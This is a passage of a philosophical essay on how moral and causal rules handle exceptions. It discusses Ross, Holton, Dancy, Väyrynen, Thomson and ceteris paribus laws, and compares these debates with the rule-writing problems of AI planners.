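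The stolen book raises a different problem. Väyrynen argues that the loan gives you no reason to return the book to the thief, so it seems wrong to say that your duty to the library outweighs a duty to the thief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, a bluffing game whose rules allow players to lie to each other. In the terms used earlier for defeaters, a weightier duty rebuts, while the theft and the rules of the game undercut. Ross's scheme has an obvious place only for rebutting defeaters.

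His terminology hides this, because "prima facie" means "at first glance", which suggests a duty that may disappear when you look more closely, as it does in the bluffing game. Ross meant a real duty that other duties can outweigh, and he later apologised for his choice of words. Philosophers now usually call such a duty *pro tanto*, from the Latin for "to that extent".

### Writing the exceptions into the rule

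Ross could answer that he had described the duty carelessly, and that the duty was always to return borrowed things to people entitled to them. Specificationists handle conflicts between moral rules in general this way. They narrow one of the rules until the two no longer conflict, so nobody has to weigh one against the other.

Henry Richardson gave the best-known account of the method in 1990. To specify a rule, you add clauses about who should do what, to whom, when, where, why or by what means. Anyone who follows the narrower rule must also be following the original, so you cannot turn "return what you have borrowed" into "return what you have borrowed or send flowers". You justify the new clause by showing that it makes your moral commitments as a whole more coherent. Most people would accept "return what you have borrowed to its owner, when he is in his right mind".

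Richardson expected people to specify rules as new problems came up, so his method does not need a finished list of exceptions, but a more ambitious version does. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, cites Russ Shafer-Landau among philosophers who respond to exceptions by arguing that our real reasons are more complex than our usual statements of them. On this view, if a reason sometimes fails, nobody has yet specified it in enough detail, and once somebody does, it will hold without exception.

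Cullity's paper in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) shows how quickly a reason for acting gathers qualifications. You might go to the pub because you would enjoy it. Enjoyment of cruelty is no reason to do anything, so your full reason must be that you would enjoy it non-sadistically. But some malicious pleasures are not sadistic. People can also enjoy watching others come to harm without feeling any malice, or enjoy destroying things when it harms nobody. Cullity suggests that the only short way to exclude all of these is to say that you would enjoy the pub innocuously, or permissibly.

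That wording covers every case because it contains the answer, like "the boat is in working order for this crossing". A rule-writer can list exceptions in plain factual terms and miss some, or use a moral word and leave the reader to work out what it covers. Judith Jarvis Thomson raised this kind of dilemma against the idea that people's rights have all their qualifications built in.

### Closing the list with "that's it"

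In a paper from the same symposium, Holton tries to close the list of exceptions without naming every one. He starts from what he calls the supersession argument. For any principle on which certain features make an act right, we can think of a further feature that would make it wrong. If we amend the principle, we can find an exception to the amended version. This seems to rule out valid arguments from principles to verdicts. Deductive logic is monotonic, so if an added fact can overturn a verdict, the verdict did not follow from the original premises.

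Holton answers that a fact that could have overturned the verdict does no damage if it doesn't obtain. So he adds a premise to that effect, which he calls "That's it". For the borrowed book, the argument becomes:

1. You borrowed this book from him.
2. If you borrowed something from someone, and that's it, you ought to return it to him.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore, you ought to return this book to him.

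"That's it" means that no true moral principle, combined with the actual facts, supersedes the principles in the argument. One principle supersedes another if its condition is more specific and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. When you learn that your friend stole the book, statement 3 turns out to be false. The conclusion still follows from the premises, as monotonic logic requires, but you no longer have any reason to accept it.

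Holton's premise resembles the assumption that abnormalities are false, and both let a short rule produce a verdict. They differ when the theft is real but nobody knows about it. A machine that minimises abnormality has still reasoned correctly, because it has no record of a theft, but Holton's argument contains a false premise and so justifies nothing. His premise also covers moral principles that nobody has formulated, whereas a machine can assume away only the abnormalities that its vocabulary can express.

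So "That's it" is harder to establish than ¬Ab. Holton accepts that if there are infinitely many principles and facts, nobody can be certain of it. But he argues that other theories need a similar premise. If your rule at a party is to talk to the most influential guest, you can't apply it from a list of guests until you know the list includes everyone. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, must likewise assume they have counted all the pleasures and pains, an assumption that is easy to overlook because the word "total" already contains it.

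Holton calls the resulting position principled particularism. It rejects one claim and accepts another that sounds similar:

- Rejected: some finite set of true principles, together with the facts, yields every true moral verdict.
- Accepted: for every true moral verdict, some finite set of true principles yields it, together with the facts and "That's it".

Holton compares this with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields all and only the truths of arithmetic, but each truth still follows from some set of axioms. Holton concludes that principles can justify a verdict someone has already reached but can do little to help find it, because we never know which principles to start from. That may be enough for a person explaining a decision, but a machine has to find the decision.

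Holton also raises a technical problem, which he credits to Timothy Williamson. An absurd principle such as "if you borrowed something, and that's it, you ought to burn it" has no counterexample, so it counts as true. A counterexample would be a case where you borrowed something, "That's it" is true, and you ought not to burn it. But in any such case, we can take the correct principle about borrowing and add "and grass is green" to its condition. The padded principle is more specific than the absurd one and gives the opposite verdict, so it supersedes it, which makes "That's it" false. Holton responds by denying that a principle padded with an irrelevant clause is a moral principle at all. He admits that it is not obvious how to work out the details, and any attempt would need a way to say which facts are relevant.

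### The argument that morality cannot be codified

Particularists think that the search for complete moral rules was a mistake. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, holds that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Particularists have several arguments, and the one that matters most for anyone writing rules goes roughly like this:

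1. A fact that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another.
2. A rule that is right in every case must therefore exclude the cases in which the fact it relies on does not count in the usual way.
3. Those cases have nothing in common that anyone can state in non-moral terms.
4. To use a rule to find out what you ought to do, you must be able to tell whether its condition holds without already knowing the moral answer.
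5. Therefore, no usable rule is right in every case.

Holism about reasons is the claim that a fact's significance can change from case to case. The fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way. Dancy's opponents, such as Joseph Raz and Roger Crisp, reply that the real reason is something larger or deeper whose significance never changes. In Väyrynen's example, the reason to keep a promise might include the facts that nobody tricked you into making it, that you were sane at the time, and that the promised act isn't itself immoral.

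Holists answer by separating a reason from the conditions it needs. Water, light and nutrition make a plant grow only if there is no frost, but we don't normally count the absence of frost among the things that make it grow. In the same way, the promise is the reason, and the absence of fraud is what Dancy calls an enabler. This distinction seems natural, but someone writing a rule still has to list the absence of frost or fraud, whether as part of the reason or alongside it.

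Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument and deny that it counts against principles. They point out that Kant was arguably a holist. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Schroeder thinks the logical point is obvious, since a general principle only has to divide the possible cases into those where a fact counts in favour, those where it counts against and those where it does neither.

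Holton gives the example of a compost heap. Adding something alkaline is good for the worms if the heap is too acidic and bad for them if it is already alkaline. Compost is holistic in Dancy's sense, but we can work out what conditions suit worms and derive a finite set of principles from that.

Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principles that happened to cover every case would be "cosmic accidents". But whether the pattern is an accident depends on what explains it, and in the compost example the worms explain it. Schroeder suggests that Dancy's real target is the idea that every reason must derive from something that is a reason in its own right. A rule-writer can give up that idea and still write a complete rule.

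Holism therefore has to be combined with statement 3, which philosophers call shapelessness. Tsu supports this statement with Wittgenstein's remarks about games. One game may resemble a second in one respect, and the second may resemble a third in another, without any feature being common to all of them. If wrong acts are like this, then killing, lying and breaking promises share nothing except that they can be wrong, and no factual description will fit all wrong acts and only those.

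Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a reply based on how people learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. Two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally.
2. So there is a true statement, perhaps infinitely long, that lists every factual way the world could be in which an act is right.
3. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases.
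4. They could not do this unless the items on the list had something in common that a limited learner could pick up.
5. A statement connecting that common pattern with rightness is a moral principle.

In effect, they claim that moral judgement resembles the thyroid experiment, where a finite set of rules lay behind the "correct" answers.

Tsu mentions Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern people can learn ought to be fairly short and clear, so it is puzzling that nobody has managed to state it, even for games. Dancy's objection draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose prototype theory describes how we learn a word like "bird". We pick up features typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers, and count a penguin as a bird because it has enough of them. No single feature has to be common to every bird.

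With this reply, Dancy explains how people could learn without a shared feature, but he may concede more than he wants. Having enough of the typical features is itself a pattern, and if the features and the threshold are definite, a finite description of it exists. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that something finite guides a competent judge. But that doesn't mean anyone can write it down as a rule with a manageable number of clauses, or that the judge's verdicts are correct in cases unlike those he learned from.

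McKeever and Ridge go further and argue that a wise person's moral knowledge presupposes a full set of exceptionless principles. Their argument depends on the wise person judging reliably across the whole range of new situations. Critics reply that practical wisdom is a skill and, like other skills, can fail in completely new circumstances.

### Default reasons and the frame problem

Particularists have to explain why some facts matter so regularly. Pain is nearly always bad, and promises nearly always bind. Dancy argues that some facts are default reasons, which count as reasons unless something prevents it. If a pain isn't bad, something must explain why, but no further explanation is needed if it is bad.

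A driver treats the engine in much the same way, needing an explanation only when the car fails to start. Cullity defends a similar notion, which he calls a presumptive reason, by appealing to what people normally expect. If you are having harmless fun, you can explain your evening by saying you enjoyed it, without adding that it was morally permissible.

A default reason can fail more often than it holds. Väyrynen argues that how often a default fails depends on contingent facts about the world, which a theory of reasons cannot settle. In a town where most of the books in circulation had been taken from the library without permission, the default reason to return a borrowed book to its lender would fail most of the time. It would still be a default, because each failure would have an explanation. So a rule-writer cannot judge from the label "default" how safe it is to rely on a rule, as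 they could from Tenenberg and Weber's 95 percent figure for the car.

Default reasons also support particularism less than they seem to. Väyrynen builds the hedge into general principles, and Mark Lance and Margaret Little prefer generalisations that hold under privileged conditions. John Horty has modelled reasons as defaults in a logic that can represent Dancy's enablers and defeaters.

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons use a problem from artificial intelligence to argue for a particularist conclusion. They use "frame problem" broadly, to mean the general difficulty of determining what is relevant. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of representations according to rules that could be written as a computer program. Horgan and Timmons argue that this approach has never overcome the frame problem,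 though people judge relevance all the time. If human thought in general does not consist in applying such rules, then people do not need exceptionless moral principles to master morality, and we have less reason to expect such principles to capture morality fully.

The argument is weaker where it moves from human thinking to morality. Even if nobody thinks by applying principles without exceptions, they might still be true, just as people speak grammatically without consulting the rules of grammar. Horgan and Timmons claim only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for the view that morality resists systematic rules.

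They also wrote before large language models, which are computer programs that often pick out what matters in a situation described to them. Judging relevance therefore no longer seems impossible for computers in general. But nobody gave these models exceptionless principles of relevance, which fits the claim that a judge can do without such principles.

### Exceptions that destroy the point of a rule

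Suppose that someone could keep adding correct exceptions for ever. The result might no longer do what people want a rule for. David Lyons made the best-known argument of this kind in 1965, against rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. Its supporters hoped to avoid the unattractive consequences of case-by-case utilitarianism, which requires you to do whatever does the most good on each occasion, even if that means breaking a promise for a slight gain. The argument can go like this:

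1. Take the rule "return what you have borrowed", and find a kind of case in which breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it. Perhaps you would enjoy the book a little more than its owner.
2. Add an exception for cases of that kind. The amended rule does more good than the original, because its results are better in those cases and the same in all others.
3. Repeat until no such cases are left.
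4. The finished rule now permits exactly the acts that case-by-case utilitarianism permits.

The finished rule is fully accurate by utilitarian standards and is no longer a separate rule. Under it, a friend who lends you a book can expect it back only if returning it turns out to be best.

Brad Hooker replies in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that an exception affects more than the cases it covers. He evaluates a moral code by what would happen if nearly everyone in each new generation grew up accepting it. People would have to teach and remember the code, and they would misapply complicated clauses, often in their own favour. Lenders would also hear about the exceptions and lend less. At some point another exception does more harm than good, so the best code consists of fairly simple rules. Hooker includes a general rule to prevent disasters, which would cover the case of the mad friend.

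This answer is convincing for human beings, although somebody still has to judge what counts as a disaster. It is less convincing for machines, because a program can easily store a hundred thousand clauses, and so the difficulty of learning them is no reason to keep its rules short. Hooker's argument still applies to machines only in that people who deal with a program need to be able to predict what it will do.

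Kant's ethics has a corresponding problem with the rules a person makes for himself, which Kant called maxims. His test for a maxim was whether you could will that everyone act on it. In one of his examples, a man is holding money for someone who has died, nobody else knows about it, and he considers keeping it. Kant argues that the man's maxim fails the test because if everyone denied having deposits that nobody could prove, nobody would entrust money to anyone, and there would be no deposits.

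In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe objected that the test is useless unless Kant specifies which descriptions of an act are relevant. Suppose the man restates his maxim as "I will keep a deposit when its owner has died on a Tuesday in March, leaving no record and one nephew in Königsberg". Everyone could act on that, and people would go on making deposits as before, because the case almost never arises. He can get nearly any act through the test by adding enough detail.

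Kantians usually reply that a maxim has to be the principle the person really acts on. The man doesn't care about Tuesdays and would keep the money on any day, so his real maxim fails the test as before. This reply handles the silly cases, but it makes the test depend on knowing his motives, and honest people also add detail to their maxims. Anscombe remarked that Kant never considered that someone might relevantly describe a lie as anything but just a lie. "I will keep a deposit when its owner has gone mad and wants to hurt someone with it" also has a narrow condition, but this one is morally relevant. The universalising test does not distinguish the detail about madness from the detail about Tuesdays, so the man needs some other way to tell a good exception from an excuse.

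### How far the analogy with planning goes

A planner's mistakes tend to show up. Its goal is written in the same language as its description of the world, so after pushing the box, the program can check whether the box is in room 1. Shakey's monitor relied on this. But when you return the stolen book to the thief who lent it, nothing appears to go wrong. He thanks you and puts it on his shelf, and a program that tests only whether the borrowed item reached the lender records a success.

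Physical and medical mistakes can also go unnoticed, as when the thyroid program issued a wrong report without a warning, and a moral mistake can be obvious, as when the madman stabs a neighbour. But you will see the stabbing as a sign of your mistake only if you already think you should have prevented the neighbour's injury, whereas everyone who turns the key agrees on what counts as the engine failing.

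Monitors, ripple-down rules and success rates all depend on telling failures from successes. A record of how often people return what they borrow doesn't show how often they should have, so somebody has to judge each case before any of these methods can use it.

People may also disagree about whether a proposed exception to a moral rule is valid. Two mechanics who disagree about whether a potato in the tailpipe will stop an engine can test it, but a pacifist and a soldier may agree about every fact of an attack and still disagree about whether self-defence is an exception to the rule against killing. Evidence can settle the factual parts of many moral disputes, such as how dangerous the mad friend is. For the rest, whoever writes a machine's moral rules has to decide whose exceptions to include, a choice that rarely arises in writing a planner.

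Finally, the people who apply a moral rule often have something to gain from an exception. A borrower who would like to keep a book has a motive to decide that this case is special, whereas a flat battery stops a car whatever the driver wants. Publishing an exception can also change how people behave. Adding "unless there is a potato in the tailpipe" to a rule about engines doesn't lead people to put more potatoes in tailpipes, but a rule that lets borrowers keep books their owners don't need will lead many borrowers to convince themselves that the owner doesn't need the book.

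## Does "unless something prevents it" say anything?

A rule with a catch-all clause such as "unless something prevents it" may exclude nothing. McCarthy raised this worry in his 1980 paper on circumscription, with the example of the common-sense rule that you can use a tool for its intended purpose unless something prevents its use. He admitted that such a statement "conveys no information" when considered "purely extensionally", meaning only in terms of the cases in which it is true. It seems to assert only that you can use the tool unless you can't. He replied that the statement is still useful because it suggests forming a plan to use the tool.

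McCarthy doesn't take back the admission in his reply. An instruction such as "try the boat first" also suggests a plan, though it is neither true nor false. So he could be right that the statement is useful even if it excludes nothing.

### The vacuity argument

The argument that such rules are vacuous goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can list all the exceptions to the rule.
2. To be true, then, the rule needs a clause that covers exceptions nobody has listed.
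3. Such a clause can only mean "unless the rule fails".
4. "P, unless not P" is true whatever P is.
5. A statement that is true whatever happens excludes nothing.
6. Therefore, the rule excludes nothing.

With a catch-all clause, the engine rule becomes:

Turned ∧ ¬Prevented → Starts

If "prevented" just means that someone turned the key and the engine didn't start, you can put that definition into the rule:

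Turned ∧ ¬(Turned ∧ ¬Starts) → Starts

No possible situation makes this false. It would be true even if no engine had ever started, and it would stay true if you replaced "starts" with any other verb.

Philosophers of science have the same trouble with what they call *ceteris paribus* laws. In *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Earman and Roberts (1999) discuss the claim that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price goes up. This is false without an exception clause, because sellers may not know about the demand, buyers may behave irrationally, or a flood may close the market. But adding a catch-all clause risks reducing the claim to saying that the price will go up unless it doesn't. Stephen Schiffer's example is that a person who wants something will take steps to get it. A stronger desire can stop her, but so can events in her brain that have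 no description in everyday psychological terms. The rule's own vocabulary therefore can't express all of its exceptions, just as a planner without a symbol for potatoes can't express one of the exceptions to the engine rule.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Carl Hempel discussed predicting the planets' motions from Newton's laws, provided that no forces act on them except their mutual gravitational attraction. This proviso rules out friction, magnetism and even, as Hempel noted, angelic influences, without listing them. In Newton's theory the total force on a planet is a definite quantity, and the proviso means that this total equals the gravitational force. The prediction can fail even when that is true, so the proviso doesn't just mean "unless the prediction fails". In such a case the theory is wrong. Something like this happened with Mercury, whose orbit drifts slightly from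 the Newtonian prediction. Astronomers looked for a hidden planet pulling on it and found none, and Einstein's theory later explained the drift.

Earman and Roberts don't count Hempel's proviso as a real *ceteris paribus* clause, because a physicist can state it completely. They also deny that fundamental physics needs such clauses. That seems right, but the exceptions to rules about engines and promises are harder to state completely, because no single quantity accounts for all of them as total force does for planets.

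McCarthy pointed out that people ordinarily talk about "something wrong with the boat" as if it were a thing they could count, as when they ask whether the missing oars are all that is wrong with it. He challenged anyone who wanted to do without such things to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in a formal language. That sentence means more than that the boat will fail to cross, because a boatbuilder could confirm it in a dry shed. Lange, in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, gives an example in which a few listed exceptions indicate what the unlisted ones are like. In the eighteenth-century British navy, only aristocrats became commissioned officers, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". A forged letter of recommendation would fit this clause,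 but a commission given to a man for his red hair would count against the generalization.

These examples show that a clause can cover unlisted exceptions and still exclude something. They don't show that every catch-all clause does.

### Thomson's dilemma

In *Self-Defense and Rights*, Thomson (1976) found a moral version of the problem in the right to life. An aggressor is driving a tank at a man who can save himself only by firing an anti-tank gun. Most people think he may fire, but the aggressor, as a human being, presumably has a right not to be killed. One solution is to argue that nobody ever had so simple a right, because the real right has exceptions built in.

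You could state the exceptions as facts, for example by saying that you have a right not to be killed unless you are trying to kill someone who has every reason to believe that killing you is the only way to survive. In one of Thomson's cases, an attacker has strapped a baby to the front of his tank, so the shot that kills him will kill the baby too. In another, borrowed from Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley will kill five track workers unless its driver turns it towards one. She thinks it is presumably permissible to fire the gun and to turn the trolley, although neither the baby nor the lone worker was trying to kill anybody. Each case needs another clause, and Thomson asks whether anyone knows what right we would end up with.

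You could instead use a moral word and say that everyone has a right not to be killed wrongly or unjustly. This version, which Thomson had once accepted, leaves nothing out, but it can't explain why the man may fire. He may fire because the aggressor has only a right not to be killed wrongly and killing him isn't wrong, but why it isn't wrong is what we wanted to explain. "One does not mind all circles," she writes, "but this circle is too small." The factual list is circular too, because its author has to work out when killing is permissible before writing each clause.

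Thomson herself thinks we have a simple right not to be killed, and that someone can infringe a right without doing wrong. Suppose you are away, a child will die without protein, and the only food available is the steak in your locked freezer. I am allowed to break in, but I owe you for the steak and the damage. If your right had an exception for starving children, I would have taken nothing you had a right to keep, and it would be hard to see why I owed you anything.

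She admits that this leaves a similar difficulty. If "your right is overridden" means only that infringing it is permissible, it explains nothing either. The phrase needs an independent account of what makes one right weightier than another.

### Two charges and a silly rule

Critics of catch-all clauses argue that a rule with such a clause has no real truth conditions, since nothing that could happen would make it false. Another charge is that the rule gives no guidance, so someone who faces a new case can't use it to work out what to expect or do.

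Whether a rule makes a definite claim is separate from whether it helps anyone decide what to do. Suppose an engineer wrote a complete list of everything that can stop an engine and locked it in a safe. The rule "The engine starts unless something on the list is present" would then make a definite claim, because a single failure with nothing on the list present would refute it. But a driver who can't open the safe couldn't use the rule to tell whether to expect a start. The advice "Try the key before you call a mechanic" does guide the driver, though it is neither true nor false.

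In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen considers the principle that an act's being a lie is always a reason against it, unless something prevents it from being a reason. He grants that this correctly allows for every exception. His main concern is that it doesn't explain why a case is an exception or help anyone recognise one. He is less worried that the clause might be meaningless, because people already agree about many cases. Nobody thinks that killing a person out of curiosity is an exception to the rule against killing, and most people think that necessary self-defence is. Since people can draw this line, an account of the clause should be able to explain how.

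A silly rule is a good test for such accounts. Take "tying the left shoe first is wrong, other things being equal". If the clause means only "unless the rule fails", this rule is just as true as "breaking a promise is wrong, other things being equal", because its defender can claim that something has prevented the wrongness every time so far. A good account of the clause should give us a reason to keep the rule about promises and reject the one about shoes.

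### A licence to infer

McCarthy's reply suggests treating the rule as permission to draw a conclusion. Default rules work like this, and a permission can't be trivially true because it isn't true or false at all. Its content lies in what a machine concludes when it knows of nothing unusual. Compare these two rules:

Turned : Starts / Starts

Turned : ¬Starts / ¬Starts

On the empty reading, "the engine starts unless something prevents it" and "the engine stays silent unless something prevents it" are both true in every possible world. But a machine that uses the first default will plan to drive to work, and one that uses the second will call a taxi. If the first machine has no record of an obstacle and the engine stays silent, its prediction was false, even though nobody has refuted the default.

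According to Earman and Roberts, Lange takes a similar view of scientific laws. He treats them as rules for drawing inferences, which scientists apply using a background understanding that nobody could fully spell out. He argues that no rule can be fully spelled out, because you would need another rule for applying it, and then another for applying that one. Earman and Roberts answer that laws look like statements, and that you can make a complete statement without giving all the rules of the language. If you claim that an apple is red and it turns out to be green, you can't escape refutation by explaining that you meant "unless someone has painted it green".

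Earman and Roberts also compare the view with astrology. An astrologer can maintain that birth time determines personality, *ceteris paribus*, and answer every counterexample by claiming that only qualified astrologers know when the connection holds. Lange replies that scientists agree about how to test their laws. But Earman and Roberts point out that a whole community could quietly redefine interference as the data come in.

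This danger is smaller for a machine, because its exceptions are in a file and anyone can check whether the potato was listed before the engine failed. Its programmer can still add an exception after every failure, much as the experts did with the thyroid rules. Those additions seem to have been mostly genuine corrections, but the test is whether the amended rules do better on new patients.

The shoe rule passes, which counts against this account. "If someone ties the left shoe first, and it is consistent to believe that this is wrong, conclude that it is wrong" is a valid default, and nothing in default logic would stop a machine from using it to condemn people who tie their left shoe first. Treating rules as licences shows how a rule with a catch-all clause can guide a machine, but we need some other way to decide which rules to adopt.

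### An independent explanation for every failure

In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a condition that would keep a *ceteris paribus* law from being vacuous. Suppose the law is that, other things being equal, things with feature F have feature G. Whenever something has F but lacks G, some fact must explain the failure and also explain something else that doesn't follow from the failure or depend on it. They also require that F and G be the kind of features that can appear in laws, and that the law have at least one actual case.

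A flat battery meets this condition because it explains the dim headlights as well as the silent engine, but a gremlin that only stops the engine doesn't. *Other Things Being Equal* defends a similar requirement, that real interfering factors must be able to explain apparent exceptions. The idea is attractive because whoever asserts the rule risks being wrong. If the engine fails and a thorough inspection finds no cause, that counts against the rule.

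Earman and Roberts object that the condition is too easy to meet. One law that meets it is that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its other properties, such as how it responds to heat. The law therefore counts as true and non-vacuous, although shape has nothing to do with conductivity.

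Gerhard Schurz proved a more general result. If a kind of event has deterministic causes that we can identify independently, the proposal's conditions allow the claim that almost any other kind of event leads to it, other things being equal. The only exceptions are events strictly connected to the outcome or to its absence. Schurz also showed that the proposal presupposes determinism. If an outcome sometimes fails to occur purely by chance, nothing explains the failure, so the condition can be too strict as well as too lenient.

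The shoe rule seems to pass here too. When tying the left shoe first isn't wrong, that's because it harms nobody and breaks no promise. These facts also explain other things, such as why nobody demands an apology.

Jerry Fodor's proposal has a related weakness. On his account, the clause indicates that some further condition, together with F, is enough for G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* calls this the method of completers and lists triviality among the criticisms of it. "Is made of copper" completes the law about spheres. You could exclude that completer because copper conducts whatever its shape, so being spherical adds nothing. But "you have promised to tie the right shoe first" completes the shoe rule and can't be excluded in the same way, because the promise leads to wrongdoing only if you also tie the left shoe first.

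Both proposals need a requirement that F be relevant to G. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can define relevance without relying on the idea of a law, which the proposals were meant to explain. This may be a serious problem for a definition, but it's less serious in practice. You can test whether shape matters by comparing copper spheres with copper cubes, and whether the key matters by leaving it alone and seeing if the engine starts anyway. For the shoe rule, you can compare two mornings that differ only in which shoe you tie first. Nobody would find a moral difference between them, but this test relies on moral judgement, so a machine can't run it with a measuring instrument.

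### What usually happens

Earman, Roberts and Smith suggest in a later paper that scientists use "ceteris paribus" to point to more respectable claims, such as statistical ones. On this reading, "the engine starts unless something prevents it" means that engines usually start when someone turns the key.

This gives the rule definite content, because the rule would be false if most attempts failed. It also gives guidance, especially with a number attached, like Tenenberg and Weber's 95 percent. The shoe rule is then false, since most people who tie the left shoe first do nothing wrong.

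But many rules that people accept don't describe what usually happens. Mark Lance and Margaret Little use the example "fish eggs turn into fish". Predators eat a great many eggs and only a small share become fish, yet the statement seems true. Väyrynen, who credits the example to Sean McKeever, imagines a lawless world where most killings are in necessary self-defence. On the statistical reading, "killing is wrong" means that most killings are wrong, which would be false there. It seems better to keep the rule and conclude that people there are often in situations that count as exceptions.

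Some laws have no instances. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, points out that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but that no planet does, because the other planets pull on it. A count of actual orbits would give this law a success rate of zero.

Statistics can also support a rule that picks out the wrong feature. Men who take birth control pills never become pregnant, so "men who take the pill don't become pregnant" has a perfect record. Väyrynen uses a similar example to show that a true generalization may fail to explain anything. A planner could use the rule to predict pregnancies without ever making a mistake, but it would waste pills if it used the rule to decide what to give men.

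These objections are strong if the aim is to capture what people mean by "killing is wrong", but weaker if the aim is to predict. A machine that applied "fish eggs turn into fish" as a default to a particular egg would nearly always be wrong. According to Väyrynen, Earman and Roberts think a hedged generalization is reliable in use only if other things are equal often enough. That seems right for predictions about single cases, even if the generalization can be true when other things are rarely equal.

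### Privileged conditions

Lance and Little explain the statement about fish eggs as a description of privileged conditions, those in which the nature of a fish egg shows itself. They treat "pain is bad" in the same way. Levine reports their point that pain can be harmless, or even part of what people value, in an athletic challenge. But it has this role only because pain is normally bad. The harmless cases depend on the bad ones for their meaning, and not the other way round. Lying in the board game Diplomacy is similar, since the players have agreed to allow what would otherwise count as wrong.

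This asymmetry would exclude the shoe rule, because people who innocently tie the left shoe first aren't relying on any background in which doing so is wrong, so their cases aren't departures from anything.

Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, argues that the comparison with fish eggs fails because the moral nature of lying can't be observed in isolation. A biologist can put the eggs in a tank, away from predators and pollution, and watch them develop. But a lie always comes with a liar, a motive, a listener and consequences, and each of these can affect whether it is wrong. If you take them all away, it is unclear that any lie remains to examine.

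Tsu also argues that the phrase "privileged conditions" may bring back the vacuity argument. If it means the conditions in which lying is wrong, "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" is true but uninformative. Lance and Little answer that anyone who understands a concept can tell in practice which conditions are privileged. Someone who understands matches, for example, doesn't strike them underwater. Lance and Little imagine people from watery Atlantis who move to the Australian outback and soon use matches successfully.

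Tsu replies that this success doesn't show which conditions are privileged. The Atlanteans could regard the wet conditions of home as privileged and the outback as a strange place where matches happen to light, and they would still strike matches in all the same places. Similarly, someone could treat the conditions in which lying is right as privileged, and then "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" would be false.

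His argument shows that behaviour alone doesn't settle which conditions are privileged, but it is less convincing as an argument that the choice is arbitrary. Manufacturers design matches to light, and it is easier to explain a wet match as spoiled than to explain a burning match as prevented from staying unlit. For lying, though, the claim that the innocent cases depend on the guilty ones is partly moral, so someone who disagrees about lying may also disagree about that.

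Levine accepts the account for lying and pain but doubts that it works for "love is good". Most love probably is good, but people tend to overlook the harm it can do, especially when they are in love themselves, so a presumption in its favour is likely to mislead them. He prefers the weaker rule that love nearly always matters morally, for better or worse. A machine using this rule would flag that it needed more information instead of going ahead on the assumption that love is good.

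### The rationale behind the rule

Väyrynen writes the reason for the rule into its clause. When a fact counts against an act, he argues, we can ask why it does, and he calls the answer the normative basis. His general form for a principle is:

Any act with feature G has moral property M, provided that it has the normative basis of G's contribution to M.

For example, a lie might count against an act because it damages a useful practice of trusting each other's word, or because the listener has a right to the truth. The principle doesn't settle which explanation is correct, but adding either one gives definite predictions. Under the first, lying in Diplomacy is harmless as long as it doesn't make the players trust each other less outside the game. Under the second, it is harmless because the players agreed to it. Lying to a government agent who asks where to find an activist so that he can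 have her killed is also an exception under the second explanation, because he has no right to the truth.

Suppose a loan gives you a reason to return something because the lender is entitled to control it. The book thief has no such entitlement, so the loan gives you no reason to return the book. The mad friend arguably does have it, so the reason exists but is outweighed. Unlike a list of exceptions, this explanation covers both cases without anyone having to write them down in advance.

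Under this account, a moral principle makes a substantial claim because it is true only if a single property serves as the normative basis. The shoe rule fails this condition because nothing about tying the left shoe first explains why it would be wrong. The clause therefore has no basis to refer to, and the rule is either false or neither true nor false.

Stephen Kearns objected that Väyrynen's account still allows a narrower version of the shoe rule. If you have promised not to go skiing, the fact that an outing involves skiing counts against it, on the basis that skiing would break your promise. The account therefore seems to produce a true principle for every trivial thing anyone might promise to do or not to do, including tying the right shoe first. Väyrynen replies that this is harmless, because such a principle applies only where the trivial feature matters. That seems a fair answer,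 since someone who has promised to tie the right shoe first should do so, and the principle doesn't apply to anyone else.

A particularist would object that lying may be wrong for different reasons in different cases, with no single basis behind them. Väyrynen answers that "lying is wrong" would then express different principles in different contexts, each with its own basis. This protects the account, but it could require as many principles as there were exceptions to replace. Whether it does depends on how many different reasons there are against lying, which we can't tell from the form of the principle.

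The exception clause may also need its own exception clause. Väyrynen allows that a normative basis can have exceptions. Even if lies are wrong because they undermine the listener's autonomy, someone may deserve to be deceived in this way. The rationale then also needs "unless something prevents it", and the vacuity argument applies to it too. Väyrynen could answer that a deeper rationale explains this exception, and that the explanations eventually reach something basic, but a programmer would have to write down each level of explanation.

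People can use such a principle without a full account of its basis. You may be unsure exactly why freedom of expression matters and still know that the reason covers academic debate and criticism of the government. Väyrynen compares this with using a description such as "the number of Supreme Court justices" without having a particular number in mind. He also sees no need to state the basis in purely non-moral terms, since people reason with moral words all the time. A program can do neither unless someone supplies an equivalent of this partial understanding.

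### Generic sentences

A different account compares moral rules with sentences like "tigers are striped" or "ravens are black", which linguists call generic. An albino raven doesn't refute "ravens are black", as Väyrynen notes, though it would refute "all ravens are black". On the generic view, "lying is wrong" works the same way and needs no hidden exception clause.

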